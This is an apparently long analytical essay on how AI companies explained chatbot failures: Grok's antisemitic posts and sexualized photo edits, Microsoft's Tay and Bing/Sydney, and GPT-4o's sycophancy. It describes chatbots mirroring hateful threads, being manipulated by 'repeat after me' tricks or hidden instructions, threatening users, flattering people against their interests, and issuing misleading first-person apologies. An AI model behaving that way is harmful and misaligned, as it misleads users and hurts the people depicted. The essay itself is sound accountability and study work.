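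Many people blamed that line at first. xAI removed it quickly, which suggests that its engineers suspected it too, although removing anything suspicious is sensible in an emergency. But Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was more likely to be the cause. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the same line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar. He also quotes Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, as saying that a larger edit two days earlier had removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results. That edit seems more relevant, because a model that treats X posts as reliable and also copies their tone is more likely to repeat them.

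Messing and Mowshowitz commented before xAI disclosed the appended block, so their doubts about the published line don't necessarily extend to the three lines xAI later identified. An explanation based on instructions is more credible now than when they wrote. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI soon restored the permission to be politically incorrect, this time asking for "empirical evidence", so it evidently didn't think the permission was dangerous by itself.

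The "deprecated" instructions were presumably once in use. If they caused similar posts then, xAI had reason to know they were dangerous and still left them where a code change could revive them. If they didn't, something else must have changed by July, and the old instructions explain the July posts only in combination with that change. It could have been the model, the new prompt or the missing warnings about X posts. xAI never said when it had used the instructions or why it had retired them.

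The public record doesn't settle this. One of the eleven lines, about not deferring to mainstream authority or media, matches wording in the official prompt xAI published in May. But Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people wasn't in the published history. That line may be older than the history, or xAI may have kept it in an unpublished part of the software. Willison recommended that xAI automatically update its public page whenever a new prompt goes live, because its manual process was clearly inadequate.

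### "Independent of the underlying language model"

xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". In a narrow sense, this is probably true, since the update changed what the model received and left the model itself alone. Readers could easily take it to mean that the model had nothing to do with the outburst, however, and xAI offered no evidence for that broader claim.

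How a chatbot responds to an instruction depends on what its model has learned. One could test whether Grok's training contributed by giving the same eleven lines and threads to several companies' models. If the others declined to praise Hitler, Grok's training would be part of the cause, even though the update did not change it. Messing told Engadget that if only a prompt line kept Grok from using Nazi rhetoric, that was like "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He said he would try to prevent hateful replies in post-training, or at least run a separate program to detect them.

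Distinguishing the model from the software around it helped xAI commercially that week. The company had just released Grok 4, with the most powerful version on a $300-a-month plan, and Musk had said that Grok would come to Tesla cars "very soon". Customers might expect a flaw in the model to affect other products that used it, whereas a flaw in the software connecting it to X would affect only X. Businesses building on Grok had good reason to want to know which was at fault. But blaming the software also let xAI protect the reputation of its main product without showing that the product was sound.

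xAI also used "deprecated code" to cover two different things. The first is a software error, in which a program sent the model text that it shouldn't have sent. The second is the text itself, plain English sentences meant to give Grok a personality. One of them described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for saying what you think without caring who objects. If a newspaper's software accidentally printed a discarded editorial, the software error would explain why it appeared that morning. The editor would still have to explain who wrote it and why anyone had considered running it.

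Later tests show how much Grok's political answers depended on xAI's written instructions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the New York Times gave Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt but picked the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, while a business version that ran without these prompts was much more neutral.

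These results partly support xAI, because they suggest that the model wasn't the main source of Grok's political slant. But they also make it hard to treat such instructions as stray code. xAI revised them on 6, 11 and 15 July, and the last revision again permitted "politically incorrect" answers. The Times recreated Grok's behavior from the prompts, so its findings concern xAI's aims and don't show what the appended block did on 8 July.

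The software engineer Sean Goedecke calls the outburst "a failure of degree, not of kind", since Musk wanted Grok to be more right-wing, but not that right-wing. This seems about right. Mowshowitz also thinks Musk would have prevented the posts if he had seen them coming, and it's hard to see what Musk gained from them. Leadership chose to make Grok more right-wing, even though how far it went was an accident.

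### Musk's two explanations

Musk gave two accounts of his own. On 9 July, he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. On 12 July, the day of xAI's apology, he complained that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and "mechahitler". He wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt, but "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model ...". He promised that the next foundation model, V7, would be much better.

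| Explanation | Where the fault would lie | Remedy that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| A code update added old instructions (xAI, 12 July) | The software around the model and the text it added | Delete the lines and test code changes |
| Grok was too compliant (Musk, 9 July) | The model's training, or instructions that made it more compliant | Make Grok better at resisting manipulation |
| Too much "garbage" in the foundation model (Musk, 12 July) | The material used in the first stage of training | Train a new model on better material |

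As descriptions of causes, the three accounts are fairly compatible, and all three could be true of a single reply. The model learns antisemitic phrases from the web and from X, and later training leaves it too willing to go along with people. The code update then adds an instruction to match the tone of a thread, and users supply a hateful thread. If any one of these had been missing, the reply might never have appeared.

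Musk's remark about "garbage" in the foundation model is the main conflict with xAI's claim that the problem was independent of the model. If that material helped to produce MechaHitler, the outburst wasn't independent of the model in any sense that would reassure a customer. Musk may have been talking about the wider difficulty of steering Grok's politics, perhaps in Grok 4, and not about 8 July in particular. The old instructions could then still have been the immediate cause, but he would still be conceding that the model was prone to such answers and that the system prompt couldn't fully correct this.

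xAI's earlier words also sit uneasily with its claim. In its first response, on 8 July, it wrote that X's users helped it to "update the model where training could be improved", as Engadget records. That was a hasty message, posted before any proper investigation, so it shouldn't count for much. A statement from the following week is more telling. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, when users asked its surname, searched the web, found a viral meme about the July posts and answered "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought about something, it searched for the opinions of xAI or Musk. xAI edited the prompt to stop both habits, but The Decoder reports that it also planned to correct the reliance on Musk in the model itself. xAI evidently knew that a prompt edit can hide a problem without removing it.

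The "too compliant" explanation matches xAI's account of how Grok behaved but differs on who was responsible. The appended lines told Grok to reflect the tone of other people's posts, so it was obeying xAI at least as much as its users. Some users also weren't trying to manipulate it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, and the remark about the name Steinberg answered a request to identify someone. Screenshots can mislead, though, because a post can contain invisible instructions to Grok, as Mowshowitz warns. Messing thought that Musk had a point about manipulation but that manipulation didn't fully explain the posts.

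Any garbage in the training data reflects developers' choices about what to train on and what to filter out. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the posts didn't surprise him, given that chatbots begin with unfiltered text from the internet. But unfiltered text is a problem for the whole industry, so it can't explain why Grok in particular called itself MechaHitler. Only weeks before the posts, Musk had invited X users to contribute politically incorrect claims, but it isn't clear whether xAI trained on any of them before July.

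### Blameless postmortems and missing decisions

A defender of xAI could argue that its July statement was a blameless postmortem. Engineers use this format because someone who expects to lose her job over a bad update will say as little about it as she can, and her colleagues may then repeat the mistake. xAI's remarks in February about a new employee who hadn't absorbed the company's culture were likely to teach its staff to keep quiet. In July, xAI identified the change, printed the text, described how it had isolated the cause and blamed no individual, which was much closer to good engineering practice.

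A postmortem should explain why a small error had such large consequences, and the company's aims are part of the answer. The defender might object that Musk's politics have no place there. The objection has some merit, since a company is entitled to want a blunter chatbot, and a program that inserts retired instructions is faulty whatever they contain. But if managers want a chatbot that risks giving offense, and they let it publish automatically on a social network, they leave themselves less room for error and need stronger checks. Blamelessness was never meant to excuse a company from explaining its decisions, and the organizations that Kroll and colleagues describe don't use it that way.

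xAI's statement is weakest on testing. xAI described its usual procedures at some length, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) and tests of the system prompt against the range of people who use X. It didn't say whether the update of 7 July had gone through any of this. If it had, the tests missed a failure that users ran into within a day. If it hadn't, a code change could alter Grok's instructions without the checks that were supposed to apply to prompt edits, and xAI had promised in May to stop unreviewed changes to the prompt. An anonymous industry expert told Harwell and Tiku that xAI appeared to be doing no red-teaming or outside assessment at all, despite having said it would. Neither that claim nor xAI's own has public evidence behind it.

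The response was also slow for a company that had promised round-the-clock monitoring. xAI wrote that it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, but it didn't disable them until 3:13 that afternoon, at least three hours after staff knew something was wrong. xAI attributed the shutdown to "increased abusive usage", which describes users' behaviour but doesn't explain why nobody had acted sooner. Also on 8 July, it announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that it had no effective filter before then. Letting Grok post without one was a leadership choice, and xAI's later account of the cause doesn't mention it.

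Members of Congress asked about several of these gaps, and xAI could have answered all their questions without naming an engineer. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), 14 senators and two House members wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. They asked which tests xAI ran before updating Grok, whether it had followed a different process in July, whether anyone had seen warning signs and released the update anyway, and what had happened to the additional checks it promised in May.

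## Blaming users and an overly compliant model

In July 2025, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", an explanation Microsoft had used nine years earlier. On this account, the harmful intent comes from users, such as someone who asks for a racist joke, and the model only follows their instructions. OpenAI has made a related argument in court, citing misuse of ChatGPT in its defense against a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide.

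Developers are sometimes right to blame users. Some people spend hours looking for wording that gets past a chatbot's limits, and they are plainly at fault for what they do with the result. But the simpler the request, the harder it is to blame the user. A developer can reasonably claim to have tried to prevent misuse if users needed dozens of attempts and an elaborate cover story, but if one ordinary sentence was enough, the developer either knew the model would answer or hadn't checked.

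Blaming only the user also overlooks the developer, who can train a chatbot to refuse requests. A photocopier can't be trained this way and copies a forged contract as readily as a real one. When a chatbot complies with a harmful request, the user and the developer could each have prevented the result, so blaming one doesn't clear the other.

### Where compliance comes from

A base model continues text rather than obeying instructions. Given the line "Write a poem about rain", it may produce more homework assignments, because those often follow such a line in its training text. Developers use post-training to teach models both to follow instructions and to decline some of them.

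Following instructions and avoiding harm can conflict. If a user asks an image model to put a stranger in a bikini, the edited picture scores well on the first and badly on the second, while a refusal does the reverse. Which one the model learns to produce depends on how much weight each reward signal carries. The developer's staff choose those weights and the training examples, so when a developer calls its model too compliant, it is describing the result of its own staff's choices.

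Developers can also restrict a model after training, through the system prompt or a separate program that checks requests and images. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that companies can "absolutely build guardrails" that look for a child in an image and make the model more cautious. Adler also cautioned, Gold reports in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, that such checks slow responses, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Developers have to decide whether to accept these drawbacks, and the decision can vary within one company. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), xAI's public @grok account has weaker content rules than the Grok app.

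Not every overly compliant answer is deliberate. A developer can want its model to refuse certain requests but train it badly, and users then find the requests that nobody tested. To tell an accident from a choice, it helps to know what warnings the developer had and how easily it could change the behavior once it wanted to.

### Tay and the "coordinated attack"

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to talk like an American teenager. Tay picked up language from the people who talked to it on Twitter and two messaging apps, and in less than a day it was praising Hitler. Microsoft took it offline the next day. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

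On Friday, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, published a longer statement. He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", but also wrote that Microsoft had "made a critical oversight for this specific attack". The company took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

The attack was simple. CNN reported at the time that when users told Tay to "repeat after me", it repeated whatever they said. Others tricked it into agreeing with hateful remarks. Microsoft had described the public data behind Tay as cleaned and filtered, but CNN noted that the same filtering didn't seem to apply to what Tay learned from users. These people only talked to a chatbot that Microsoft had invited them to talk to, though the word "attack" suggests a break-in. Coordination probably explains how quickly Tay's feed filled with abuse, but a single troll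 could have used the same tricks.

Microsoft had some reason for optimism, since XiaoIce, its similar chatbot in China, had 40 million users and no such trouble. Lee also wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but missed this one. That is believable, although getting a bot to repeat a slur is one of the first things a troll would try. Microsoft accepted responsibility for failing to predict the trick, but its decision to let a bot learn from strangers in public with so little filtering mattered more.

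Even so, Lee's statement is fairly candid about the parts that both users and the company played. The remedy fits both, because Tay was to stay offline until engineers could "better anticipate malicious intent".

### Bing's long conversations

Another Microsoft chatbot was insulting people in February 2023, the same month that Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, said that after Tay it "had to go solve all of these problems" to avoid repeating its mistakes.

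On 7 February, Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine, Bing. It included a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology and was open to testers in a limited preview. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* reports that when a user asked for showtimes for the latest *Avatar* film, Bing insisted that it was still 2022 and the film wasn't out yet, then called the user "unreasonable and stubborn". In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, the chatbot said its name was Sydney and it loved him.

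The Bing team published an explanation on 15 February, which the technology site GeekWire quotes. The team traced the trouble to "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions", in which Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into replies with the wrong tone. According to the team, this happened because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the tone of the person asking. The team wrote that the copying took "a lot of prompting", so most people wouldn't run into it.

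This explanation is technically plausible. A chatbot normally receives the earlier conversation as input along with each new message, so the developer's instructions make up a smaller share of the input as the chat gets longer. xAI later gave a similar explanation for Grok's posts about Hitler, except that xAI's own prompt had told Grok to reflect the tone of a thread. The figure of 15 questions is also unusually specific, and anyone in the preview could have checked it.

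"Prompted/provoked" is less careful. Every chatbot reply is prompted, and "provoked" implies that the user did something wrong, when the person who wanted to see *Avatar* had mainly told Bing the correct year.

The team also wrote that people were using Bing for "social entertainment", which it "didn't fully envision". It presented this as good news about a product finding its market. But it isn't surprising that some people wanted to chat, since Microsoft had built a search engine that chatted in the first person and had let conversations run for as long as two hours.

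Microsoft tried to fix the problem by changing the product. It proposed a way to restart a chat and a control for how creative the answers should be, and within about a week it had capped the length of conversations. GeekWire's reporter thought the press was making too much of unusual cases, and Microsoft said 71 percent of users' ratings were positive. These points may be a fair defense of Bing as a product, but they don't show whether Microsoft had any warning.

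Microsoft may have had a warning before it launched the new Bing. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a message posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, about eleven weeks before the launch. Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with another robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney allegedly answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, and said that what it learned there had informed the new Bing.

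This evidence has limits. *Fortune*, which published Mollman's article, couldn't authenticate the replies, though they resemble what Roose and others saw in February. The AI researcher Gary Marcus first suspected a hoax but then decided it wasn't one. Microsoft declined to comment on the exchange. The Indian tests used earlier models, which could have misbehaved for different reasons. The complaint also may never have reached the Bing team. Ben Schmidt, who spotted the message, observed that the Microsoft representative replying to it had no idea what was going on.

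The engineers had a warning if the complaint reached them. Even if it didn't, Microsoft was testing a chatbot on the public without a reliable way to find out that it was abusing people. Scott told Roose that such behavior "would be impossible to discover in the lab", which may be true, but Gupta was using the chatbot outside the lab.

### Grok's edited photographs

In late December 2025, users discovered they could tag Grok under someone's photo on X and have it edit the picture. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes. The legal publication Lawfare explains that Grok could post the result in the woman's replies, so she received a notification for each new image. According to Gold, the detection company Copyleaks thought the trend might have started with adult-content creators who used pictures of themselves for marketing. Other users then did the same to women who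 had apparently never agreed to it. On 28 December, Grok produced a sexualized image of two young girls.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest in Grok's image feature then surged. Between that day and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Musk was advertising the feature while it was undressing people, though he didn't start the trend and these totals don't show how much of the growth he caused.

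Several groups tried to estimate how many of the images were sexual. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers the period around Christmas. The *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, covered the peak.

| Who made the estimate | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
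| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualized images of women |
| CCDH | A random 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualized images of men, women or children, including more than 23,000 of children |

Other figures differ more. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* cites a researcher named Oh, who calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks found about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December, an estimate Copyleaks called "conservative".

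The researchers counted different things. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, while Copyleaks looked for a lack of consent, which is much harder to judge from a picture. The three estimates in the table don't separate people who asked for pictures of themselves from people whose photos strangers had altered. CCDH's figure for children rests on 101 images in its sample. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, from The Decoder, gives CCDH's overall total as 4.6 million, so each sampled image represents 230. Sampling error alone allows for roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images of children, and mistakes about age would add to the uncertainty.

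### A warning to users and a change to the product

The first xAI employee to respond, Parsa Tajik, treated the problem as a flaw in the product. On 1 January, Tajik thanked a user for raising the issue and wrote that the team was "looking into further tightening" its guardrails. On 2 January, Grok's account posted, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them".

Musk and X's Safety account then held users responsible. On 3 January, Musk wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X Safety later promised to remove such material, permanently suspend accounts and work with law enforcement where necessary.

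The police should investigate anyone who asks for sexual images of children, so the warning itself was justified. But comparing these requests to uploads shifts responsibility from xAI to the user. Someone who uploads an illegal picture already has it and the platform only carries it, whereas here xAI's model made the picture and xAI's account published it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told CNN that the episode made xAI look more like a deepfake nude site than like OpenAI or Meta. She also noted that Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, has never blocked prosecution for federal crimes such as those involving child abuse imagery.

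The harm also did not depend on harmful intent. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* describes how Samantha Smith, a survivor of childhood sexual abuse, gave Grok a childhood photo of herself to test whether it would alter the image, and it did.

On 14 January, Musk went further, writing that he knew of no "naked underage images" made by Grok, "literally zero", and that Grok produced images "only according to user requests". Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it* also quotes his claim that Grok refuses anything illegal. He added that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes do something unexpected, in which case xAI would fix the bug immediately. The first claim may be true in a narrow sense, because the best-known complaints concerned children in underwear or bikinis, and CCDH counted sexualized images, which need not show nudity. The remark about hacking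 fits the evidence badly, because plain requests worked. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) gives "remove her clothes" as an example.

X announced its main restrictions the same day. It had already limited image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers on 8 January, and Channels Television's *Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026) reports that it called this an "extra layer of protection". Requiring payment makes abusers easier to identify but doesn't stop the model from making the image. The new measures blocked the Grok account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also blocked users from generating such images of real people on X in places where they were illegal.

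The remedy therefore changed the product, although the warning eleven days earlier had been aimed at users. X also kept its measures against users, and ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* mentions reports to law enforcement in the same announcement. But the number of images fell because the company made Grok comply less, rather than because users behaved better. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis. They also found that it still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its app and website continued to produce sexual images in private.

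The company made that decision under pressure. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok the previous weekend, and Britain and California had opened investigations. This helps explain the timing, but it also suggests that Grok had lacked restrictions earlier more because of the company's priorities than because of technical difficulty.

Gold's reporting is consistent with this. One source told her that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and, in a meeting shortly before the episode, had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Three members of xAI's small safety team announced around then that they were leaving. The sources are anonymous, and Gold doesn't establish why the three left. She also cites a November report by The Information, a technology publication, that staff at X feared the image tool "could lead to the spread of illegal or otherwise harmful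 images". If that's correct, staff had foreseen almost exactly what happened.

Musk has also defended some of Grok's permissiveness as policy. According to the Irish news site TechCentral.ie, he said its adult setting allowed only upper-body nudity, in line with what R-rated films show in the United States. Reasonable people can disagree about where the limit should be, but a company that sets one is responsible for enforcing it.

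xAI has continued to pursue users. On 14 July 2026, it sued one over AI-generated child abuse material, which Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* describes as one of the first times an AI company has taken a customer to court for what he made with its tool. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM* takes the suit as an acknowledgment that Grok can still produce such material. That depends on when he made the images. If xAI's allegation is true, though, it is hard to square with Musk's assurance that Grok refuses anything illegal.

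### Apologies that Grok wrote

The most widely quoted admission in the affair came from the chatbot. On 31 December, Grok's account posted a message to the "Community" that began, "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025". Defector's *Who's Responsible For Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot* reproduces the message, which described the image of the two girls, called it "a failure in safeguards" and claimed that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues".

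Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that a user had asked Grok to write the apology. It lists Reuters, Newsweek and CNBC among the outlets whose headlines still said that Grok had apologized or was fixing its guardrails. The Daily Beast's headline, *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*, presented the chatbot's text as an admission by the company. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* reported that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility".

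This confusion led an executive at RAINN, an organization that works against sexual violence, to criticize xAI for "saying" that the cases were isolated. Grok had described the images of minors as "isolated cases" in another post. xAI itself had sent CBS its automated reply to the press, "Legacy Media Lies".

Readers can't tell from the account name alone whether xAI's staff or Grok wrote a post on @grok. Staff had used the account in July 2025 to apologize for the MechaHitler posts. A statement like that commits the company, because its employees approved the words and regulators can hold it to them, but text that Grok generates for a user commits nobody, even if it is accurate.

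The "lapses in safeguards" post was almost certainly generated too. It was a reply to a user who had been raising the issue, and Gold describes it as something Grok posted when prompted. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) observes that it echoed Tajik's earlier message. Grok may have been paraphrasing him in stronger terms, since Tajik had written that the team was "looking into" tighter guardrails and Grok wrote that it was "urgently fixing" them. The Daily Beast found that Grok later told another user that it didn't generate images of children in bikinis at all.

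xAI didn't ask for the apology, so it would be unfair to accuse the company of planning it. It did build a chatbot that writes about its conduct in the first person, and it let that chatbot share an account with official announcements. Futurism noted that most of the acknowledgment of wrongdoing had come from Grok. Labeling staff-written posts, or publishing them from a separate account, would remove much of the ambiguity at almost no cost.

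### Whether a chatbot can apologize

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce text in the form of an apology but cannot apologize. They begin with the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the weightiest kind of apology, which has twelve typical features. For example, the speaker acknowledges the facts, accepts blame that is really theirs, addresses the victim and commits to reform. A recorded message about a long wait on the phone has very few of these features, and they think a chatbot's apology does no better, though it uses more words.

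Smith treats his list as an ideal, so something that falls short of it may still be an apology. The paper therefore adds two arguments. The first, about language, is that apologizing is an act, like giving a verdict, and requires the right standing and attitudes toward one's own conduct. A chatbot writes "I'm sorry" because people wrote it in the training data. The second, about morality, is that an apology repairs a relationship between parties who can recognize each other as accountable and change their behavior on purpose. Chatbots tend to apologize whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified.

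Some philosophers think language models have states somewhat like beliefs, which would weaken the argument about language. The authors doubt this, and add that beliefs about the world wouldn't give a chatbot the first-person attitudes an apology needs.

Another objection is that people can play along. If a chatbot writes that a museum opens at nine, pretending that it has told us something is harmless because it helps us learn about the museum. The paper accepts this for statements of fact but rejects it for apologies, because pretending that a chatbot is sorry tells us nothing about the world beyond the chatbot. The paper allows that this might change if a future system apologized more profusely for more serious errors and didn't apologize when it had done nothing wrong.

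Grok's apology met some of the criteria on Smith's list by describing the facts and mentioning ethical standards. But it addressed a "Community" rather than the girls in the picture, and Grok had no power to change its own safeguards. As a corporation, xAI has no feelings of remorse either, but it can change the product, compensate victims and answer to a regulator, which probably matters more to the people in the pictures than remorse.

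Users may still care how a chatbot apologizes. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who's Sorry Now*, a preregistered study, meaning they registered their plan for collecting and analyzing data in advance. Their 162 participants read invented chats in which a user named Alice caught a chatbot in an error. The chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to her because she was a woman, cited an article that didn't exist, or got a booking time wrong. Participants then chose between apologies shown in pairs. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry", an explanatory one gave the cause of the error, and an empathic one emphasized the effect on Alice. All three came with the same correction.

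Overall, participants preferred the explanatory apology and liked the rote one least. When the error was sexist career advice, however, they preferred an empathetic apology, and the explanatory one did not do significantly better than a bare "I'm sorry". The explanatory apology blamed stereotypes in the training data, which some participants took as an excuse. When the error was an invented article, no preference was statistically reliable.

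The career advice result is weak evidence that citing a technical cause in an incident statement sounds more like an evasion when the error is a moral one. But the study didn't measure how people judge companies. Every apology came from the chatbot, so the study couldn't compare these with apologies from a developer, and it didn't test a chatbot that corrected itself without apologizing. The errors were also small, and Alice always ended up satisfied. She was both the user and the person wronged, whereas the women in Grok's pictures usually hadn't asked Grok for anything.

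## Blaming the training signal

A chatbot that flatters people is also complying with them, since it gives them answers they seem to like. When OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it blamed its own training rather than users for rewarding the flattery. A few days later, it added that releasing the model had been a mistake. Google had given a similar technical explanation in February 2024, when Gemini drew historically inaccurate pictures, but it disclosed much less about its decisions.

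An explanation based on training is harder to check than one based on a system prompt. Users found Grok's February 2025 instruction within days and could read it. They never see a company's reward signals, so they can only judge a training explanation by how well it fits the model's behavior and by what insiders later disclose.

### Three explanations in a week

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". The *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that ChatGPT then told a mocking user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fueled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

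Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design, gave the first explanation from inside OpenAI, and he blamed the system prompt. He wrote that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found a fix. Willison (2025) published the old and new prompts side by side. The old one included "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included an instruction to avoid "sycophantic flattery".

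Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled out the line about vibes as the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The line had looked like an obvious cause, similar to the line about tone that xAI blamed for Grok's posts that July. The new prompt was a stopgap while OpenAI restored the previous model. The prompt edit helped, but this was weak evidence that the old prompt had caused the flattery, because an instruction not to flatter can reduce flattery whatever its cause.

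OpenAI published its first official statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). A longer one followed on 2 May. The table compares the two.

| | 29 April | 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too much focus on "short-term feedback" | Several changes that together weakened the main reward signal |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | A normal part of training | An additional reward signal introduced with this update |
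| Tests before release | No account of them, only a promise to expand them | Good results overall, no test for sycophancy, some unease among expert testers |
| Decision to launch | Not mentioned | "the wrong call" |
| Main remedies | Better use of feedback, changes to training, more choice of personality for users | Letting behavior problems block a launch |

The first statement was probably true but incomplete. Its weakest part was the suggestion that the problem came partly from serving 500 million people a week with one personality, because "a single default can't capture every preference". A choice of personalities would help people who want different amounts of warmth, but it wouldn't make praise for a bad business plan any less misleading to someone who enjoys it.

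Willison (2025) called the first statement "relatively thin". He compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage, which seems fair. He was also surprised that OpenAI was apparently using the thumbs ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. In the first statement, OpenAI said it already used the ratings to teach its models, which is hard to reconcile with the second. Both statements could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for instance to choose examples for the model to imitate.

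GPT-4o was already learning from users' preferences before OpenAI added the new signal in April. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices.

### How approval can outweigh honesty

OpenAI's April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Including a reward based on thumbs ratings made sense, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is less informative, since people give one to answers that pleased them as well as to answers that helped them. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

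The following illustration uses invented numbers. A user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The two weights must add up to 1, so if approval has a weight of *w*, the primary reward has a weight of 1 − *w*. The totals are:

- honest answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w* = 0.8 − 0.5*w*
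- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one when the weight *w* is above 0.25. At a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.66. At 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.69 and the honest one 0.65, so training makes flattering answers more common.

The two cases differ only in the weight, so "the training signal caused it" can be a true explanation and still involve a human choice. Even if the company chooses its weights by trying many combinations and keeping the one that performs best, somebody has chosen what counts as best.

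Staff also decide how the primary reward treats flattery. If a stricter design gave the flattering answer only 0.4 on that reward, the answer would win only if the approval weight were above 0.4. At a weight of 0.3, the honest answer would win by 0.65 to 0.55.

OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, and the same numbers illustrate how that could happen. Suppose the thumbs ratings give approval a weight of 0.15, and another change has the same effect as adding a further 0.15. The honest answer wins with either change alone but loses with both, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong. But OpenAI also tested the finished model, and this can't explain why it missed the problem there.

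OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". Memory had made flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. It didn't disclose what the primary reward signal measured or how much weight any signal had. It also didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings to see whether the flattery went away. The mechanism is plausible and more specific than anything xAI disclosed in May 2025, but nobody outside OpenAI could test it.

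### What OpenAI admitted about the launch

The mechanism explains why the model flattered people, but not why OpenAI released it. In its longer statement, OpenAI also described its testing. The automated tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which the company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of everyone else.

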